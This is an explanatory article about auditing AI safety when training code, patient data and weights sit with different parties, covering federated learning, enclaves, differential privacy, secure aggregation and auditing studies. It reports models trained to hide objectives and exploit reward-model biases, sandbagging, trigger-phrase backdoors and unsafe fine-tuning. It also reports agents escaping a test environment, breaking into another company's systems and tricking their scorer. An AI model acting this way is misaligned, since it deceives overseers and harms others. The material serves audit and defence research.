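# Verifying AI safety properties when no single party sees both the training code and the data

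## Who holds the code, the data and the weights

Training an AI model takes a program, data and computers, and usually a single company controls all three. Where law, contract or rivalry rules that out, several techniques let organisations train a model together while each keeps its own part secret. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), by Daly, Xiao and colleagues at Google, mentions hospitals that train on medical records, banks that train fraud detectors, and Google itself, which trains the word predictions of its Android keyboard this way. This secrecy makes the finished model harder to check for safety, because most ways of checking assume an *evaluator* (one of the parties, an outside auditor or a regulator) who can look at whatever seems relevant.

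For example, three hospitals and a software vendor might want to build a clinical assistant, a chat program that summarises a patient's history and drafts advice for the doctor. No hospital is allowed to share its records with the vendor or the other hospitals. The vendor has spent years on its training recipe and will not show it to the hospitals, which also buy from its competitors. Each hospital is a *data holder*, a party that owns training data and does not disclose it to the others. The vendor is the *code holder*, the party that supplies the training program and often the model it starts from. A regulator who asks whether the assistant is safe cannot get a complete answer from any of them, because none of them has seen both the recipe and all the records.

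### What training consists of

The *training data* in this case might be doctors' notes, each paired with a summary that a doctor judged good. The *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A modern language model has billions of them. The *training code* is the program that adjusts the weights. It runs the model on a small batch of examples and measures how far the answers are from the desired ones. Then it calculates, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the *gradient*. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

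The vendor would probably start with a base model already trained on general text, rather than with random weights, and continue training it on the hospitals' notes. This is called *fine-tuning*. The vendor's secrets then include the starting weights as well as the program and the settings (how large each step is, how many passes to make, which answers to reward).

Gradients can reveal training data because the program computes them from that data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey of the field, notes that someone who knows the previous weights and one participant's update can sometimes infer a training example from them. A hospital that shares updates may therefore expose patient information even if the records never leave the hospital.

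### Four ways to divide the material

In *federated learning*, a server sends the current weights to each hospital, which trains them further on its own records and returns the changes for the server to average. In *on-premise fine-tuning*, the vendor delivers its program and base model to a hospital, which runs the training on its own machines. *Enclave training* brings code and data together inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. *Multiparty training* uses secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result jointly while each keeps its input hidden, often by splitting every number into random-looking shares (secret sharing).

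| Setting | Who sees the training code | Who sees the data | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The vendor; usually also each hospital, for the part that runs there | Each hospital, its own records only | The vendor's server and normally every hospital |
| On-premise fine-tuning | The vendor; also the hospital, unless the program arrives in sealed form | The hospital where the training runs | The hospital, unless they are sealed; the vendor, if the contract returns them |
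| Enclave training | Anything from the vendor alone to the general public | Each hospital, its own records only; the machine's operator sees none | Whoever the program releases them to |
| Multiparty training | Normally all who take part in the computation | Each hospital, its own records only | Nobody, until the parties jointly reveal them to an agreed recipient |

Strictly, the condition is that no single party sees both the training code and every party's data. The settings meet this condition in different senses, and one may not meet it at all.

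In medical federated learning, developers can read none of the local data sets, and each hospital can read only its own. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) coined the term "federation opacity" for this in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*. The code is much less secret. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a project on cardiovascular risk in which the server sent each site the application, the starting weights, the workflow instructions and the settings. Some systems also have the hospital review training jobs. Fed-BioMed, a framework for medical research, runs no job until the site has approved it, according to Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025) in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*. On phones, users can inspect the source code of some systems,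 while others remain proprietary, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice*. They add that participants have little means of verifying what the server does with the updates they send.

A hospital in a federation may well hold the client program, the current weights and a third of the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a typical setup in which the server and the selected clients all see each new version of the model. *FuSeFL* (2025) considers this a defect because it gives an expensive model to participants the developer may have no reason to trust. The vendor in the example should probably worry about this too, since plain federated learning protects the hospitals' records from the vendor much better than it protects the vendor's work from the hospitals.

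On-premise fine-tuning fails the condition if the hospital can read the program, because the hospital then sees both the code and the data. The vendor still can't see the data, but that is a weaker property. The vendor can deliver the program in compiled form, which makes it harder but not impossible to read, or encrypt it for an enclave, which turns the arrangement into enclave training. If the vendor takes the tuned weights afterwards, they may contain fragments of the hospital's records, because language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text.

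Enclaves allow the widest range of arrangements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can conceal the program, the input, the output or all of these. BeeKeeperAI, a real platform close to the hospital example, conceals both the developer's algorithm and the hospital's data. According to Microsoft, both arrive encrypted and are brought together only in the enclave. The platform grew out of a collaboration that the University of California, San Francisco began in 2020 with Fortanix, Intel and Microsoft, according to UCSF's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*. Google's keyboard system takes nearly the opposite approach to code. Phones upload encrypted data that only a published program can process, and the operator of the machines cannot read the data. Daly and colleagues still let the program's author keep some per-user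 processing steps private. Google's system meets the condition that no single party sees both the code and the data because nobody reads all the data, whether or not the code is secret. Participants in all these systems depend on *attestation*, a report signed by the hardware that states which software the enclave is running.

In multiparty training, the parties agree on a function to compute, so they normally know its steps. They hide only the inputs, which are the records and, if the vendor wishes, its starting weights. The usual description, that "nobody sees anything", therefore overstates the secrecy. The parties could in principle hide the program as well by treating it as another input, but this would make an already slow method slower. Some schemes hand both the model and the data to a small group of servers, and the secrecy then lasts only as long as those servers do not pool what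 they hold.

### Claims about the model, the data and the run

Which of these gaps matters to the regulator depends on the claim. A *property of the model* depends only on the finished weights, for example that the assistant refuses at least 99 of 100 requests for a lethal drug combination. Anyone who can query the model can test this, at least for the questions they think of.

A *property of the data* concerns what the training set contains or lacks. For example, the hospitals might claim that nobody has planted notes that teach the assistant to recommend a certain drug whenever an inconspicuous phrase appears. Testing the model is a poor way to check this claim, because an evaluator who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it.

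A *property of the run* concerns how the training was done. For example, some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors read it for signs of bad intent. If the training program rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model may have learned to write what graders like, and its reasoning becomes much less useful as a warning. Whether the program did this is a property of the run that may not be visible in the weights and can't be determined from the patient records.

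A developer who holds the code, the data and the weights can make all these claims about one model. Google did so for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) states that the developers filtered certain personal information out of the data and kept the training run within a privacy limit of ε ≤ 2 (defined below). The finished model scores 11.24 on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, against 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without such a limit. Google published the weights, so outsiders can repeat the TriviaQA test, but they have to take Google's word for the filtering and the privacy limit.

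One further result is harder to classify. The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches. This looks like a property of the model, but nobody can repeat the test without the training text. Similarly, testing what the clinical assistant remembers from the hospitals' notes would require both the vendor's weights and the hospitals' records.

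### Commitments

An auditor who arrives after training cannot be sure that the file they are given is the one used in training. A *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that fixes a file without revealing it, removes part of this doubt because the owner cannot swap the file later.

Suppose that before training starts, the vendor attaches a long random number to its program file and puts both through a hash function. A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, such as 64 characters, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. The vendor gives the string to the three hospitals, who learn nothing about the program from it. If a patient comes to harm a year later, the vendor shows the program and the random number to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result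 with the hospitals' string, which will not match if even one comma in the program has changed.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if a hospital committed to a "yes" or "no" on whether its data include children, anyone could hash both words and see which one matches. A hospital can commit to its data in the same way. If it commits to each record separately, it can later open the ten records an auditor picks and keep the rest hidden.

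A commitment does not show that the vendor ran the program it committed to, or that the program is harmless. Attestation can link the committed program to the run. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that gathers statistics from users' devices. The operators publish a program's source code and hash, and each device uses attestation to check that the enclave is running a program with that hash before it sends anything. Because the code is public, the hash only fixes which program was published, whereas a full commitment would also keep the program secret.

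### Differential privacy

The hospitals will also want to know how much the finished assistant can give away about one patient. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Take two data sets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one additional record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

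Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. Here M is the whole training run and its result is the set of weights. The probabilities come from noise that the training code deliberately adds, typically to the gradients, after capping how much any one record can contribute.

For ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Leaving δ aside, no outcome of the training is more than 2.72 times as likely with a given patient's record as without it, or vice versa. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes this in terms of an attacker, whose odds of a correct guess change by at most a factor of e^ε when someone takes part. If an insurer is 50% confident that a certain patient was in the training set, no analysis of the weights can raise that confidence above 73%. If it starts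 at 1%, it could reach about 2.7%. With ε = 10, the factor is roughly 22,000, and the insurer's confidence could rise from 50% to near certainty without any breach of the guarantee.

The term δ is a small allowance added to the bound set by ε. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as the probability that the guarantee is broken. Ponomareva and colleagues more carefully distinguish mild failures, in which a slightly looser bound still holds, from catastrophic ones. A procedure that had a one-in-a-million chance of publishing every record, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.000001. Developers therefore choose very small values, about one in ten billion for VaultGemma.

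There is no agreed value for ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that the literature recommends values below 1 but practitioners use larger ones. They propose that the data's custodian first decide how far an attacker's odds may rise and derive ε from that. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for machine learning. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had launched more than thirty keyboard models, with ε ranging from 0.994 to 13.69. Large values can still be useful, because the bound describes a worst case and known attacks on finished models usually achieve far less. But even ε = 1 does not support a promise that re-identifying a person will be impossible, which NIST, the US standards agency, gives as an example of vendors' claims.

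The hospitals should also ask what counts as one record. In VaultGemma's training, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a sequence counted as a separate record. If the vendor counts each note as a record, a patient with forty notes has much weaker protection than the quoted ε suggests, and a patient treated at two of the hospitals may appear in both data sets. A per-patient guarantee across all three hospitals is a stronger claim than a per-note guarantee.

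Whatever the unit, ε describes the procedure that produced the weights. A run without any noise could in principle have produced exactly the same weights, so a hospital that receives the assistant with a certificate reading "ε = 1" cannot confirm it by examining them. The hospital needs some other reason to believe that the vendor's program added the noise.

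## What each kind of safety evaluation needs to see

If the vendor could legally hold the patient records as well as its own program, it could run at least seven kinds of safety evaluation on the clinical assistant. A behavioural test puts questions to the model and grades the answers. A dangerous-capability test does the same for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a weapon or automate a cyberattack. A white-box test uses the model's weights or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

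An evaluator can also read the training data, or trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it, for instance by calculating which records' gradients pushed the weights towards a bad answer. To check the training run, the evaluator reads its logs and the reward function, the part of the program that scores answers during training. Most training programs also save copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints*, and the evaluator can compare these to find when a behaviour appeared.

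| Evaluation | Answers | Weights | Data | Code | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| Dangerous-capability test | Needed | Help if the model may be hiding an ability | – | – | – |
| White-box test | Needed | Needed, or at least the activations | Help | – | – |
| Reading the training data | Help | – | Needed | – | – |
| Tracing a behaviour to training examples | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, for how the program measures error | Help |
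| Reviewing the reward function and logs | – | – | Help | Needed | Needed |
| Comparing checkpoints | Needed, from each version | Help | – | – | Help |

Here, an input is "needed" if the test has to use it, whether or not the evaluator has to read it. For example, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights.

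In the hospital example, the vendor can run or permit most tests that need no patient data, and each hospital can read its own records. Tracing a bad answer to a patient's note and testing what the assistant has memorised both require material from the vendor and the hospital.

### The auditing game of 2025

A test can miss a problem even when the evaluator has all the inputs it needs. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the AI company Anthropic that studied this. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

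The objective concerned the *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. Reward models have biases. Suppose the clinical assistant's reward model gave extra points to every summary that named a branded drug. An assistant that had learned of this bias might name brands wherever it could, to raise its score rather than to write a good summary. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, the group in the game trained its model to exploit biases of this kind, and then trained it specifically not to reveal that it was doing so. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version built on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B in which the biases are fictional, so an outsider cannot recognise the exploits from the answers alone.

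The teams' methods included behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internals, and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). That team also had no training data, and the DeepMind report concludes that success "relied heavily" on samples of that data.

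That conclusion is plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it. Only one team failed, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure alone cannot show which mattered. The game also included no harmless model, so it could not show how often such an audit would wrongly flag one.

### What the weights are worth

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

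With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the weights. They used a helper model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. The agent often had the relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis.

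The winning tools worked partly by recovering traces of the training data. One behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. This requires broader query access than a normal chat window, which does not let anyone write part of the model's reply or have it write the user's messages. The hospitals might also object to this access, because the same technique could extract fragments of patients' notes from the clinical assistant.

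Two other papers describe cases where access to a model's internals gave auditors no clear benefit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, have given auditing agents no clear gains. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI auditor with a calculation tool did equally well whether it saw a network's weights or could only query it. Those networks were simulated, though, and a language model is much harder to test exhaustively with queries.

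White-box tests do better when the evaluator already knows roughly where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The method compared the model's activations on prompts that set off the behaviour with its activations on harmless ones, and in all six runs the top-ranked internal feature matched the planted objective. But a regulator would need to have those prompts already, and finding them is much of the work of an audit.

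Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends on the question. More queries greatly improved estimates of how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people, while access to its internals hardly helped. Internals mattered more for detecting lies by language models. The researchers trained detectors on labelled replies and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on only the text and word probabilities of 3,000 replies reached 0.90, while one trained on 100 replies with a single layer of activations reached 0.92. With maximum access and data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the detector had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A regulator should not take a high score on one kind of lie as evidence that the detector would catch a kind nobody had thought of.

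They also tested whether an auditor can catch a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, and access to its internals raised the average score to roughly 0.7. This matters whenever the owner runs the model on the evaluator's behalf.

A model may also underperform on purpose in dangerous-capability tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of testers five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and white-box detectors, the testers had classified one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models,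 but it sometimes improved the others as well. Permission to fine-tune is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging.

### What the data and the checkpoints are worth

AuditBench did not give its agent the training data, so the clearest measurement of how much the data help an auditor comes from an earlier experiment. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI auditor without access to the weights assess 13 fine-tuned models, eight of them deliberately made harmful in ways that ordinary filters miss. At a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless models, the auditor caught 1.4% of the harmful cases by querying the models and 23.1% by reading the data. It caught 56.2% with the data, queries and several further tools, including one that summarised the whole data set and one that ran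 tailored tests.

The data helped because the auditor could use them to decide what to ask. Some models misbehaved only after a particular phrase, which the auditor could find in the training examples and then type. An evaluator who could read the hospitals' records might find the phrase in the planted notes in the same way. Simply adding queries to data access did not help (20.3%). The percentages are rough, since each set of tools faced only 100 audits of harmless models and a single false alarm decides where the threshold lies, but the gap between 1.4% and 23.1% is large and is consistent with the DeepMind report's interpretation of the 2025 game.

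Checkpoints can also help an auditor choose which questions to ask. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied models that abandon an answer when the user insists on a different one. For the open model Tülu 3 70B, the researchers tried to predict the questions on which the finished version gave way most. When they used the checkpoint from the model's previous training stage, 90% of the questions they picked were among these, compared with 50% when they used a sibling model with the same origin. An auditor with time for only a few hundred questions would therefore gain a lot from access to that earlier checkpoint.

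Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally. If a fault grew gradually out of thousands of ordinary patient notes, someone reading the data might find nothing suspicious.

### Levels of access and the owners' objections

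*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator can try only a limited number of inputs, and the choice reflects what the evaluator already suspects. Without knowing the model's design, the evaluator may also misjudge why an input led to an output. AuditBench weakens the case for current white-box tools, but not for giving evaluators information about how the model was made, which Casper and colleagues also wanted.

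The owners reply that access exposes models to theft. Goyal and colleagues note that companies also resist access to protect trade secrets and personal information. The fear of theft has some basis, since Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023 and the complete weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI.

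The RUSI report uses three levels of access. At AL1 (black-box), the evaluator can query the model and gets basic documentation. AL2 (grey-box) adds partial access to the internals, such as the probabilities of output words, and may include permission to fine-tune. AL3 (white-box) gives the evaluator access to the weights, activations, gradients and training data, and full documentation of how the developer built the model.

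A matrix then rates the security risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. The risk of model theft is medium for queries, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers, and high for reading the internals. Access to training data brings a high risk that a rival will reconstruct the developer's methods. The report describes permission to change the internals as the most dangerous, since it allows someone to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning requires this permission, so an owner has strong reasons to refuse the best method against sandbagging. The ratings are indicative judgements from workshops and consultations with experts. Google, which has an interest in the findings, supported the project.

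The scale fits a developer who can grant full access, but in the hospital example no single party can offer AL3. A regulator might get complete access to what the vendor holds and none to the data, a combination none of the three levels describes.

### Fixed tests and open-ended investigations

An evaluator who is not allowed to see an input can still have a machine compute something from it, if the evaluator knows in advance what to compute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that works this way. A researcher proposes a question, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

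In 2023 the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers examine its recommendations without seeing the real records. The researchers developed their code on mock data from the company, which then reviewed the code and ran it on the real records. The researchers learned that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The same approach could work, for instance inside an enclave, for counting how many of 1,000 dangerous requests the clinical assistant refuses, or for a lie detector with a fixed threshold.

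In many of the successful audits above, by contrast, the auditor chose later steps based on earlier results. The AuditBench agent asked about different companies' staff only after it had seen the model invent users from Anthropic, and Egler and colleagues' auditor typed the trigger phrase only after it had read the data. An open-ended investigation needs a person or AI agent who can look at intermediate results and ask unplanned questions. The owner may have to approve each new question, and each answer discloses a little more of what the owner wanted to hide.

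An owner can also admit investigators and restrict what they ask. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Any lead that pointed to an earlier date was therefore outside their remit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found within that week, including about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes and coordinated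 efforts over several days to trick the program that scored them.

A machine could easily count how many of the hospitals' notes contain a given phrase without showing the notes to anyone. But somebody has to suspect the phrase before they can write that test, and the people who can read the notes are best placed to notice it.

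## Federated learning: when the server sees only combined updates

In federated learning, the vendor's server receives only updates to the model's weights. The hospitals can hide their individual updates with *secure aggregation*, a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of all the updates. This protects patients' privacy but removes most of the evidence about what each hospital contributed.

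### One round of federated averaging

Many federated systems use some version of *federated averaging*, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, but the steps are the same for hospitals. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current weights. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a fixed number of passes and returns the new weights. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result:

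w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights that participant k returns, nₖ for the number of examples it trained on, n for the total number of examples, and w′ for the new shared weights. A hospital that trains on twice as many notes as another counts twice as much in w′.

Suppose one weight is 0.500 when the round begins. After training, hospital A returns 0.504, hospital B 0.499 and hospital C 0.503. If all three have the same number of notes, the new weight is the average, 0.502. The hospitals could instead send only their changes, which are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.003. These sum to 0.006, and adding a third of that to the old weight again gives 0.502. The server needs only the sum, not the individual changes. If the hospitals have different numbers of notes, each multiplies its change by its number of notes before sending it, and the server divides the sum by the total number of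 notes.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks worked badly when they had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone, which is why every round begins from a shared model. Letting participants train for longer between exchanges also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with exchanging gradients after every step. The drawback for an evaluator is that each update condenses many training steps that nobody outside the hospital observed.

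### Adding up updates that nobody can read

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that in common language models, at least one weight per word changes only if that word occurs in the training text. Anyone who reads a single hospital's update could therefore list words from its text, which might include the name of a very rare disease. The sum of all the hospitals' updates reveals only that at least one hospital used the word.

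Their protocol hides each update behind random numbers called *masks*. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 20, A and C on 35, and B and C on 12:

| Hospital | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20 | +35 | – | 59 |
| B | −1 | −20 | – | +12 | −9 |
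| C | 3 | – | −35 | −12 | −44 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 59, −9 and −44, adds them and gets 6. In general, participant i sends yᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is its update and pᵢⱼ = −pⱼᵢ is the mask it shares with participant j. Real systems do this for every weight and let the totals wrap around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. They draw the masks evenly from the whole range, so each masked number looks random by itself.

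Suppose instead that the updates were 40, −37 and 3, and that A and B had agreed on −16 rather than 20. Hospital A would send 40 − 16 + 35 = 59, hospital B would send −37 + 16 + 12 = −9, and hospital C would send −44 as before. The server would receive the same three numbers, so no analysis of these messages can distinguish an ordinary round from one in which two hospitals' updates were large and opposite in sign.

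The simple version fails if a participant goes offline. If hospital C disappears after the masks are fixed, the server gets 59 − 9 = 50 from the other two, although their updates add up to 3. The remaining 47 consists of the masks they shared with C. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have the participants split their mask secrets into shares beforehand and give these to one another, so that the survivors can help the server remove the leftover masks. But C's message might only be late, and a server that had already recovered C's shared masks could then read its update. To prevent this, each participant adds another, private mask. For each participant, the survivors help the server recover either the shared masks or the private one, but not both.

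For 1,024 users and about a million weights, the full protocol requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. The server's work grows with the square of the number of participants, which becomes a problem for larger groups. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a successor, SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks with only a few neighbours, so that communication and computation grow only slightly faster than the number of participants.

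Secure aggregation hides individual updates much less well among three hospitals than among ten thousand phones. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives an example with three members, in which one may drop out and one may collude. The protocol still hides everything except the sum, but in such a small group the sum reveals a lot. A hospital that receives each new version of the model can subtract its own contribution to get the sum of the other two. If one of those two has dropped out, the hospital gets the other's exact update.

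Bonawitz and colleagues also assume that users follow the protocol. Their analysis covers a server that tries to learn individual users' updates or misreports who has dropped out, but not a hospital that submits a harmful update. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to detect backdoors despite secure aggregation, notes that the encryption lets an attacker submit erroneous parameters of any kind.

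### Proving that an update is not too large

The server could at least require each hospital's update to stay within a size limit, which would rule out a 40. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for this. Each participant commits to its update and attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* that the update is within the limit. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The server can add the commitments together without opening them, so they are compatible with the masks.

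With a limit of 5 in the hospital example, the updates 4, −1 and 3 pass, while 40 and −37 fail. A real update has millions of entries, so the limit applies either to the largest entry or to the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Honest participants shrink any update over the limit before sending it.

Lycklama and colleagues chose size limits partly because checking them takes little computation. Other defences compare participants' updates and discard the outliers, which under secure aggregation would require general-purpose multiparty computation and an impractical amount of computing. They tested the limits on small image classifiers. Without a limit, a single dishonest participant could make the model misclassify a common kind of image in a single round. With a suitable limit, every strategy they tried failed. A tight enough limit also stopped a dishonest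 participant that took part in every round, and the model lost hardly any accuracy on its main task.

The limits were much less effective when the target was a rare kind of image. Learning systems have to memorise some unusual examples to handle them at all, and few honest participants hold examples that would correct a false one. This is a problem for the hospitals because a planted note with an inconspicuous trigger phrase is also a rare example.

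A proof that each update is within the size limit therefore shows that no hospital's update outweighed the others in one round, but not what the model learns from it. An honest children's hospital might exceed the limit because its patients are unusual, and a hospital with dangerous notes might stay well below it.

### Unsafe data in federated language models

The main risk for the clinical assistant may be fine-tuning on unsuitable data, rather than a deliberate attack on a single weight. Language models usually go through safety training before release, in which they learn to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B with ten simulated participants, then used a classifier called MD-Judge to assess the finished model's responses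 to harmful requests. It classified 66.15% of the responses as safe when all ten participants held ordinary conversations, but only 25.96% when three of them held harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

Six established defences, which examine or combine participants' updates more robustly, raised this to at most 27.88%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the updates being similar, because both ordinary and unsafe examples teach the model to answer a request directly and in detail.

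Their repair continues training the combined model on the server after the last round, without using the individual updates. The server uses 1,000 examples of its own, including refusals of harmful requests. When another language model wrote the examples, the share of safe responses rose to 84.23%, higher than when the training data contained nothing unsafe, and a score for general helpfulness hardly changed. Examples from an existing data set worked less well (44.23%).

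This repair is attractive to the vendor because it needs neither the notes nor the separate updates. But the tests covered obviously harmful requests. They do not show that the repair would remove a bias toward a certain drug if the bias appears only after a trigger phrase, and whoever runs the server could hardly write training examples against a phrase they don't know.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier and is meant for participants who hold unsafe text without realising it, for instance in old emails. The server first trains a small classifier with 25 million weights to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion. Each participant runs the small classifier on its own device. When it flags a prompt, the device uses a refusal as the preferred answer and the original unsafe answer as the rejected one. The model then learns to make the refusal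 more likely.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with ten participants and training data that was 40% harmful. The filter reduced the share of harmful requests the finished model complied with in a standard test from 30.8% to 14.0%, compared with 10.8% before this training. Deleting the flagged examples instead gave 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the refusals. The filter prevented only part of the drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score was 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% with the harmful data and 38.9% with the filter. Automated attacks that kept rewording their requests still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 67% against the original model.

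Hospitals would have to test such a filter on their own notes before using it. Doctors often write about overdoses, self-harm and poisons, and a filter trained on chat messages might well replace good summaries of such cases with refusals.

### Defences that read each hospital's update

In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the server judges participants by what they send. The participants use LoRA, which reduces the computation needed to fine-tune a language model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones that act as a correction to the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, each participant trained 3.41 million additional weights instead of the eight billion original ones.

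Before federated training begins, the server trains a simple classifier, the *probe*, on LoRA updates labelled as coming from safe or unsafe data. During federated training, the probe estimates how likely each participant's update is to come from unsafe data. The server multiplies each participant's usual share of the average by a safety factor between 0 and 1. If the average factor is very low, the server skips the round.

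With three unsafe participants out of ten, ordinary averaging produced a model whose responses MD-Judge rated safe in 14.81% of cases. The best version of the defence raised this to 77.12%, about the same as without unsafe participants (75.77%). On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 44.23% to 96.92%. Training took 2 hours 40 minutes with the defence and 2 hours 35 minutes without it. In the best version, each participant trains a second copy of the LoRA weights for the probe, which raised memory use from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. In the tests on Llama, this version caught at least 99% of unsafe updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe ones.

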